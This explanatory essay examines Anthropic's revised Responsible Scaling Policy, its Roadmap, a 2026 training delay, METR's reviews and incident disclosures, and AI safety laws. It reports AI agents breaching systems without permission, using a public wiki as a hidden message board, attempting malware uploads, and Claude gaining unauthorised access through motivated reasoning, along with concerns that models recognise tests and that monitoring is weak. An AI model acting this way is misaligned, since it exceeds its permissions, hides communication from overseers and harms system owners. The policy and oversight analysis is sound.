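The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if Anthropic goes ahead largely because its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. If Anthropic also thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and press for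 regulation. METR's original escape clause made much the same steps a condition of continuing, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the company to report what it did but sets no minimum.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into separate claims with different degrees of confidence, rather than applying a pass-or-fail threshold. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have undetected severe misalignment in all circumstances, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if they did. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is a questionable reviewer because the report assesses whether Claude can be trusted.

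The August report's introduction also describes how the RSP has changed since the previous report. The changes concern the thresholds for automated research and new weapons, the dates a report covers, redactions, and the governance and review of the reports. Readers therefore learn about changes to the rules from the risk assessment itself, without having to find the changelog.

### The case for and against the redesign

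Karnofsky wrote that he favoured nearly all of the redesign. He expected achievable goals to lead to more work, and risk assessments to be franker once an alarming finding no longer forced a pause. GovAI preferred the change to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but thought the redesign made dangerous deployments more likely.

Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding that even if Anthropic kept all its current commitments, almost none would meaningfully constrain its decisions about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he wrote, but "They decide what is a good argument." In the copy of his essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, he said the parts that mattered most were the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust could veto a major advance.

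His complaint about arguments is fair, but it also applied to the old RSP, because Anthropic decided for itself what counted as adequate protection under ASL-3. But if Anthropic had judged its protections inadequate, the old policy would have required it to stop. Now the same judgment would lead to an unfavorable Risk Report, and the company could continue in most circumstances.

Others objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic employees had told the LessWrong critic to hold the company to the RSP, and that critic now has less reason to believe its new promises, including the one to publish Risk Reports. Karnofsky can reply that the company can keep its new commitments, but Anthropic will have to keep them for years to show this.

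The redesign may also lead competitors to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic credits its first RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" six weeks after RSP 3.0. No evidence connects the two changes, and OpenAI already had its clause about rivals, but a company that wanted to drop a similar promise could now cite Anthropic as a precedent.

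### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times by July 8. Version 3.1, dated April 2, stated explicitly that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic said had also been true under version 3.0. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more say over external review.

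Version 3.3, of May 26, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Three weeks earlier, in its Roadmap, Anthropic had described the danger as a model that could significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert backing to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new definition requires a more capable model, one that can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could do all the work without recruiting one. But it lowers the bar for harm, since the weapon now only has to be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

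The company explained version 3.4 in more detail. The main change concerned automated AI research, where a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could double the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together that makes a ninefold gain. Twice the pace means two such years' progress in one:

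9 × 9 = 81

Readers had asked what would happen if AI sped up research while something else slowed it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains also make a ninefold gain. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before and might continue at the same rate. To cross it, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

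That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But if the chip shortage ended, the AI tools would still be there and progress could jump to 81-fold without any warning from the threshold. The definition matters more than it did under the old RSP, because it now also determines when the duty to delay can apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs external review.

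The other changes in version 3.4 were smaller. Anthropic must now give an unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It said the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. A report may also leave out anything that happened in the 30 days before publication. In return, Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction, which its previous report had already done. Readers can see what changed and why for most of these decisions, even if they disagree with them. As of December 2, the RSP page still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

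### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on February 19, 2026. It keeps their original wording in an archive, *Previous goals*, so readers can compare what it planned with what it did.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Logged as met on April 2, with two projects |
| Report on how data retention affects safety | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
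| Estimate what it would take to work under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Logged as met on July 8 |
| Build a prototype that links a model's outputs to its weights | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Keep Claude in line with its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met; retired October 19 |
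| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 |

The last of these is the best evidence for the new approach. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and in February it said it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together, though it was only moderately confident of succeeding. By October it had built an automated system and compared it with months of outside submissions, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filter. In its Roadmap, Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outside testers.

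The goal was ambitious, and Anthropic had said in advance how it would judge success. But Anthropic chose the measure and reported the result itself, and it had not yet published the fuller account it promised.

The extreme security project shows why a company might want goals it can change. On May 5, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to the end of September because it wanted the same people to work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. Karnofsky had worried that the old RSP drew attention away from such work. By October, staff had built prototypes and listed the controls they would need, but they had put little effort into the physical security in the original plan. "Broadly achieved" seems fair, though an outside grader might have stressed the gap in physical security.

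Anthropic did worst on the goal about Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. As planned, it checked a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it reasonably stopped doing it routinely. But it had also promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, partly by seeing whether its methods could detect models that it had deliberately made misaligned, and it admits that it did less of this than it had intended. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals work best for alignment, and did not set a replacement.

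An earlier, less noticeable edit to the same goal changed its deadline. The company had promised to publish any new version of the constitution within 90 days of changing it internally. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If staff changed the constitution on March 1 and deployed such a model on September 1, the deadline would move from May 30 to November 30.

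These edits also affect the RSP, because Anthropic's plan for models that can automate AI research draws on the Roadmap, including the work on testing alignment. The policy describes the Roadmap as "subject to change", so the company can do less about its most serious threshold without changing the policy the board approved. Anthropic does promise to "strive to avoid" weakening goals merely because it can't meet them.

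Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the target date for its broad security improvements is July 1, 2027, which could be months later. Two other goals, automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, are due on January 1.

One entry in the log is evidence against the theory behind the Roadmap. After finishing the report on data retention, Anthropic decided that a public, dated goal would not help with the next stage, because other internal processes would move the work forward. If so, some safety work gets done without a public goal. The early success with jailbreaks might have been such a case, since nobody knows how quickly staff would have built the system if the company had kept the goal private.

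In October, Anthropic added two policy goals. By December 15, it is to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By January 15, 2027, it is to publish a framework for targeting the pace of AI development, because AI could advance faster than safety work and government can keep up. The framework would offer options to policymakers but would not limit Anthropic. The company can also meet this goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal, so it could hardly fail except by missing the deadline.

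### The delay announced in November 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had begun to do so.

News reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed the release or the training of new models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the "general release" of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay in training. Rojas (2026) supports the second description in the most detailed account, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reporting that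 Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Starting it later will probably delay the model's release, but existing models remain available to customers.

Rojas reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

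The RSP's own example gives a rough idea of how much six weeks matters. If AI normally makes a ninefold gain in a year, then in six weeks it gains a factor of

9^(6/52) ≈ 1.3

At twice the pace, the factor is about 1.7. Both factors are well below the fourfold increase that used to trigger a new round of tests at Anthropic. The delay could still be valuable if the company uses the time well, and moving 100 people may matter more than the later start.

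### Whether the RSP required it

The RSP almost certainly did not require the delay. Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards laws he would like to see. He also writes that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

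Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report from earlier that month that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. This is thin evidence, but even if it is right and the part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have had to delay only in the two situations the appendix describes. Amodei wants governments and industry to slow the whole field, which suggests he thinks the company is in neither situation.

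The old RSP might not have required a delay either. The answer would have depended on whether staff expected the new model to cross a threshold before its safeguards were ready, which Anthropic had found very hard to determine. Because the delay was voluntary, the company could act without determining this. Discretion has that advantage when tests are inconclusive, though the old policy also allowed Anthropic to be more cautious than it required.

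### What a voluntary delay can show

Anthropic slowed down nine months after RSP 3.0, though critics of the policy had feared it never would without a binding rule. Slowing down took some staff time and may have weakened its position against competitors.

The six-week delay is much weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if caution were expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors apparently did not expect a serious loss. A fixed commitment matters most when a company would lose a great deal by keeping it, for example because a rival has just released a better model or because the safeguards would take years to build.

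Nolan also reports that AI safety advocates, once among Anthropic's closest allies, were increasingly criticizing the company. If their criticism contributed to the delay, public expectations still influenced Anthropic after it dropped its promise. But people may expect Anthropic to pause partly because of its earlier promises, and that expectation could fade.

Outsiders also see only the delays a company chooses to announce. If Anthropic's staff had asked for a delay before some other model and Amodei had refused, the public would probably not know. A voluntary delay is evidence of how the company acted on one occasion, but under a fixed rule people can at least ask about each new model whether the rule applied and whether the company followed it.

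The decision to end this one depends on whether Anthropic's leaders are satisfied. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that claim has little reason to be reassured by Amodei's satisfaction.

At the same time, Anthropic announced another measure that may prove more informative. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new model to improve future ones, even when Anthropic is behind a competitor and two weeks seem a long time to wait. RSP 3.4 contains no such rule, although Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic wrote the waiting period into the RSP, it would need the board's approval and a public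 changelog entry to remove it.

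## How outsiders can check a policy that keeps changing

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when it made a decision on May 20, 2026. Version 3.2 applied that day, but version 3.3 replaced it six days later, with a different threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The journalist would need version 3.2, the reason for the change, and the evidence Anthropic had when it made the decision. Someone the company doesn't control would also have to judge whether that evidence was good enough.

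Changes to a policy's text can be easy to track. Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 on its policy page, with redlines for most of the smaller revisions. Changes to the evidence are harder to follow. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, because it expected the company to revise the section on automated research. It added an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. Readers who had only the second review could not have told how much METR's opinion depended on changes Anthropic had made after the first.

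### METR's October review

In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

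The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Zach Stein-Perlman and an Anthropic employee had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they agreed that a model was probably safe because it was weak. This kind of reassurance won't last as models improve, however carefully the company follows its policy.

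Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An invented example shows why this matters so much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring result, the chance that the risk is high is

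(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

The result has barely changed the estimate. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would lower the chance of a high risk to below 3%. A reader of the Risk Report sees a reassuring result in both cases, so someone has to examine the methods.

Some withheld examples in the internal report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had promised to disclose each redaction, but readers can see from a marked redaction only that something is missing. Only a reviewer who had seen both versions could tell them that the missing passages made the safeguards look worse.

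Outsiders' questions can also help the company itself find problems, even when it hasn't broken a promise. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier, similar exchange, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

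### Deeper access and heavier redaction

Five days before METR published the October review, Anthropic announced that it would work more closely with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company would therefore give a METR team access similar to an employee's and let the team publish its conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

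Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes for a Ukrainian technology site the terms on which Anthropic gave independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but could still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

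The first results from METR's deeper access came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. So an outsider with good access could accept the company's conclusion about the danger while doubting how it applied its own rule, and a verdict of "low risk" alone would have hidden that doubt.

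METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

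Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, since a company worried about the pace of AI shouldn't help its rivals go faster. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of each is involved. The loss is greater here because readers had to rely on METR's judgment of the evidence they would most have wanted to judge themselves. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

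Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rivals could then copy practices that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate. Publication would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the company. If an evaluator spends weeks inside a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job.

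Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and METR did not publish its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation either. But the November assessment fell well short of her standard. METR described the gaps, which is valuable because it helps readers decide how much to discount the conclusions, but they still can't check the reasoning.

### When the RSP requires an outside review

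RSP 3 requires Anthropic to get an independent review of a Risk Report only if a model is "highly capable" and the report is "significantly redacted". The first condition is a very high bar, as GovAI explains, because the model must be able to fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The reviewer must assess, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

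The second condition makes some sense. If Anthropic publishes all its evidence, anyone can criticise it, so an appointed reviewer is less necessary. But if a model could help a small team build a dangerous weapon and could not automate research, Anthropic could redact half of its report on that model without triggering a mandatory review.

Anthropic also decides whether both conditions hold. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no one is required to check the redacted report. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that an informed outsider can disagree with Anthropic about whether a model is below a threshold.

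The RSP separately provides for a third party to check every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the right people without assessing the report's argument.

Karnofsky favours outside review, but the redesign he led doesn't make review of Risk Reports mandatory until late. Anthropic's stated reason, according to GovAI, was that no well-established organisations existed to do it more widely. Qualified reviewers were in fact scarce. An evaluator needs to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and Anthropic thinks it should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Few people meet both requirements, since many of the experts work for AI companies or used to. A company that made review mandatory too early might also have had to either accept a poor reviewer or miss a deadline.

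GovAI replies that Anthropic could have helped to create the missing organisations, for instance by committing to work with them once they existed, which would have shown that there was demand for their work. As things stood, Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. The events of October strengthen GovAI's case, because within eight months of RSP 3.0 Anthropic had found several evaluators it was willing to give access. However, the new arrangement depends on an announcement and any agreements behind it, so Anthropic could end it without changing the RSP.

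Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, partly fixed the circularity. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can therefore ask for a review even when Anthropic thinks no threshold has been crossed. But the Trust has to notice a problem first, and much of what it knows comes from the company's briefings.

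### How independent the reviewers are

A reviewer with complete access may still be too close to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff, and cites METR's disclosure that some of them have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants, who must normally stand aside if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

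METR's published reviews are evidence against the strongest version of the criticism that social ties make reviewers lenient. METR said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and later called part of the August report far from adequate. The reviews can't show which criticisms METR never made, or whether reviewers who meet the staff socially are slower to suspect them of bad faith.

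Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back, which is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and they can act on what they find, while METR can only publish. Publishing may be enough when a company cares about its reputation, and who could compel the company is a legal question.

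Until then, employees are best placed to notice a breach. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of the RSP. In February 2026 it introduced an updated policy internally on reporting noncompliance and protecting staff from retaliation, and it published the policy in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

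The informal route could matter more than it seems. Staff disagreed for months about whether ASL-3 security covered insiders. An engineer who is unsure what a rule covers may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it when perhaps nobody has. Asking a question is easier, and the company would learn from repeated similar questions which sentences in its policy are unclear.

Staff report breaches of the policy to the company itself, whereas pilots send their reports to NASA. Version 3 of the policy also requires less, so staff have fewer breaches to report. An employee who thinks a model's safeguards are inadequate might do more good by checking the company's reasoning, since at least 200 staff can compare the unredacted Risk Report with what they see at work.

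### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders can judge a framework's text without access to the company. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored only 52%.

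Nearly all the companies had the same large gaps. They did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had thought of yet. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Someone who thinks nobody can yet put a meaningful number on the chance of an AI catastrophe would give the missing figures less weight.

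The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts considers published policies and other evidence, such as how a company tests its models and shares information. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. A well-written framework therefore doesn't guarantee a good grade, which is useful, but a single letter does little to identify which promise a company should fix.

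Both kinds of score go out of date quickly. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025, six published a revised framework between January and July 2026. Anthropic's score is for a version of its RSP that still contained a commitment to pause, which the company has since deleted. Anyone who now quotes that score for "Anthropic's RSP" is crediting or blaming the current version for text it no longer contains.

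A score based on a framework's text can also be wrong about what the company does, even on the day the score appears. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonest answers, the kind of concrete commitment scorers want, but exempted a model that exceeded it. By contrast, a scorer who read only OpenAI's framework would miss a safety practice, since the text doesn't mention that the company now hosts outside assessors.

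Scorers could reduce the first problem by tying each score to a named version of the policy and publishing their reasons for the score. If a company changed its testing schedule, they would need to reconsider only the criteria that depended on it. The second problem calls for regular contact with the company. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than a separate assessment for each model release. Periodic assessment also suits a policy that changes between releases, though a model released just after one assessment could be in use for months before the next.

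### OpenAI's published incidents

A company can also publish what has gone wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) by October 16, 2026. Most of the cases were from May or June, and some of the agents had accessed other people's computer systems without permission.

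Incidents can give outsiders evidence that the company doesn't control. A company can reword an inconvenient promise in its policy, but it can't change the account of an incident as easily when the victims have their own records. Hugging Face knew that someone had breached its systems, and others could read the pages of an old German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board.

Those outside records mattered because OpenAI's first accounts were incomplete. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI only partly explained the Hugging Face breach at the end of July, and that METR's investigation in August showed it was much worse than the early announcements implied. They are committed opponents of building more powerful AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who take a calmer view of the technology, also report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology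 view of loss-of-control incidents* that many more cases surfaced over two weeks in September, including an attempt to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before anyone announced it.

The total of 19 cases is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was learning. If most of them date from May and June, the company may have fixed the cause by July. But it is just as possible that its staff searched those two months hardest, or had not yet found later cases. The count depends partly on how hard people look, as it does with drug errors on hospital wards.

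The Medicare case shows that outsiders can lack prompt notice of incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

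A delay like this can have two causes. If OpenAI did not notice the breach for most of that time, its monitoring failed and its staff had nothing to learn from, which is a failure of learning. If OpenAI noticed early, it may have been correcting the fault without telling the victim, which is a failure of accountability. A company can do well at one and badly at the other, so outsiders need three dates for every incident to tell which failure occurred: when it happened, when the company found it, and when it told the people affected.

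Anthropic published most of this information for one of its own cases. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the company disclosed it on September 9. Detection took about seven months, and disclosure took at most about one month more. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found nothing else as serious.

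The prospect of outside review helped before METR published anything. The company also explained how its first search failed and what it did differently the second time. Readers need this information to recognise learning.

Anthropic was less consistent about the cause of the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but that had not been enough to prevent the incidents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. The cause matters because a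 misconfigured test needs a new setup, while a model that rationalizes breaking rules may need different training. A company under pressure has a reason to prefer the diagnosis that costs less to fix.

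## What law and government agreements require

AI companies published their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but California, the European Union and New York have since required the largest developers by law to have some form of framework. California's *SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

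SB 53 requires less of companies than some lawmakers wanted. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly describes a yearly outside audit of each company's compliance, starting in 2030, but the final law does not include it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, finds the same pattern across the United States, where the most demanding state bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

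### What SB 53 fixes

The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and how the company decides when to update the framework.

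Lawmakers let companies decide how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold and what must happen when it does, but they defined the harm that companies have to consider. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm, so a weapon that injured 500 people could meet the law's definition but not OpenAI's.

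SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a material modification. Zhu found no fall in the share of poorly announced changes after the law took effect.

Under SB 53, a company decides what its framework contains and can change it, but the state can enforce whichever version is in effect. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

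The 30-day period leaves unclear whether a company can act on a change to its framework before publishing it. A framework might bar a company from releasing a model until expert testers have failed to get past the model's filter. If the testers succeed and the company releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. But if the company deletes the rule on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new text with a justification three weeks later, it could argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general could argue that the published version was still binding. Anthropic's promise to publish changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before they take effect is stricter, but it is voluntary.

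Critics also doubt that anyone would notice a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", while safety requires verified compliance.

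The law makes it easier for some employees to report violations. If an employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents tells the attorney general that the company has broken the law, the company may not punish them for it. The company must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and a monthly update on what it has done about their report. Such an employee could report that a required test never took place. But if the framework says only that the company tests models "as appropriate", the employee may have no violation to report.

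### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance by other means. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a company that signs the code must write a safety and security framework, confirm it before a model goes on the market, and notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models.

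Unlike California, the European Union relies mainly on a regulator to read the framework. The AI Office gets the full text and its updates, while the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Companies can therefore show the regulator details that would help an attacker if published, but researchers comparing two versions may have only summaries.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it to more closely resemble California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both laws now cover models that give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which the Forum considers a relatively high standard. The amendments also widened the act in one respect, by removing a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

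| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and code) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Review of the framework** | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| **After a change** | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why in a changelog; send the update to the AI Office within five business days | As in California |
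| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator |

The EU can fine companies for breaching the AI Act, though not for breaching the code itself, and its fines can be much larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

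All three regimes set firmer rules for how a company revises its framework than for what the framework contains. The European code has the firmest rules on revision, because it requires the company to assess each year whether it followed its framework as well as whether the framework was good enough. A company that missed its own testing deadline would have to identify the lapse and plan a remedy.

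### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months and expects to be late in one round out of ten. With four rounds a year, it should expect 0.4 breaches, which exposes it to penalties of up to

0.4 × $1 million = $400,000 a year.

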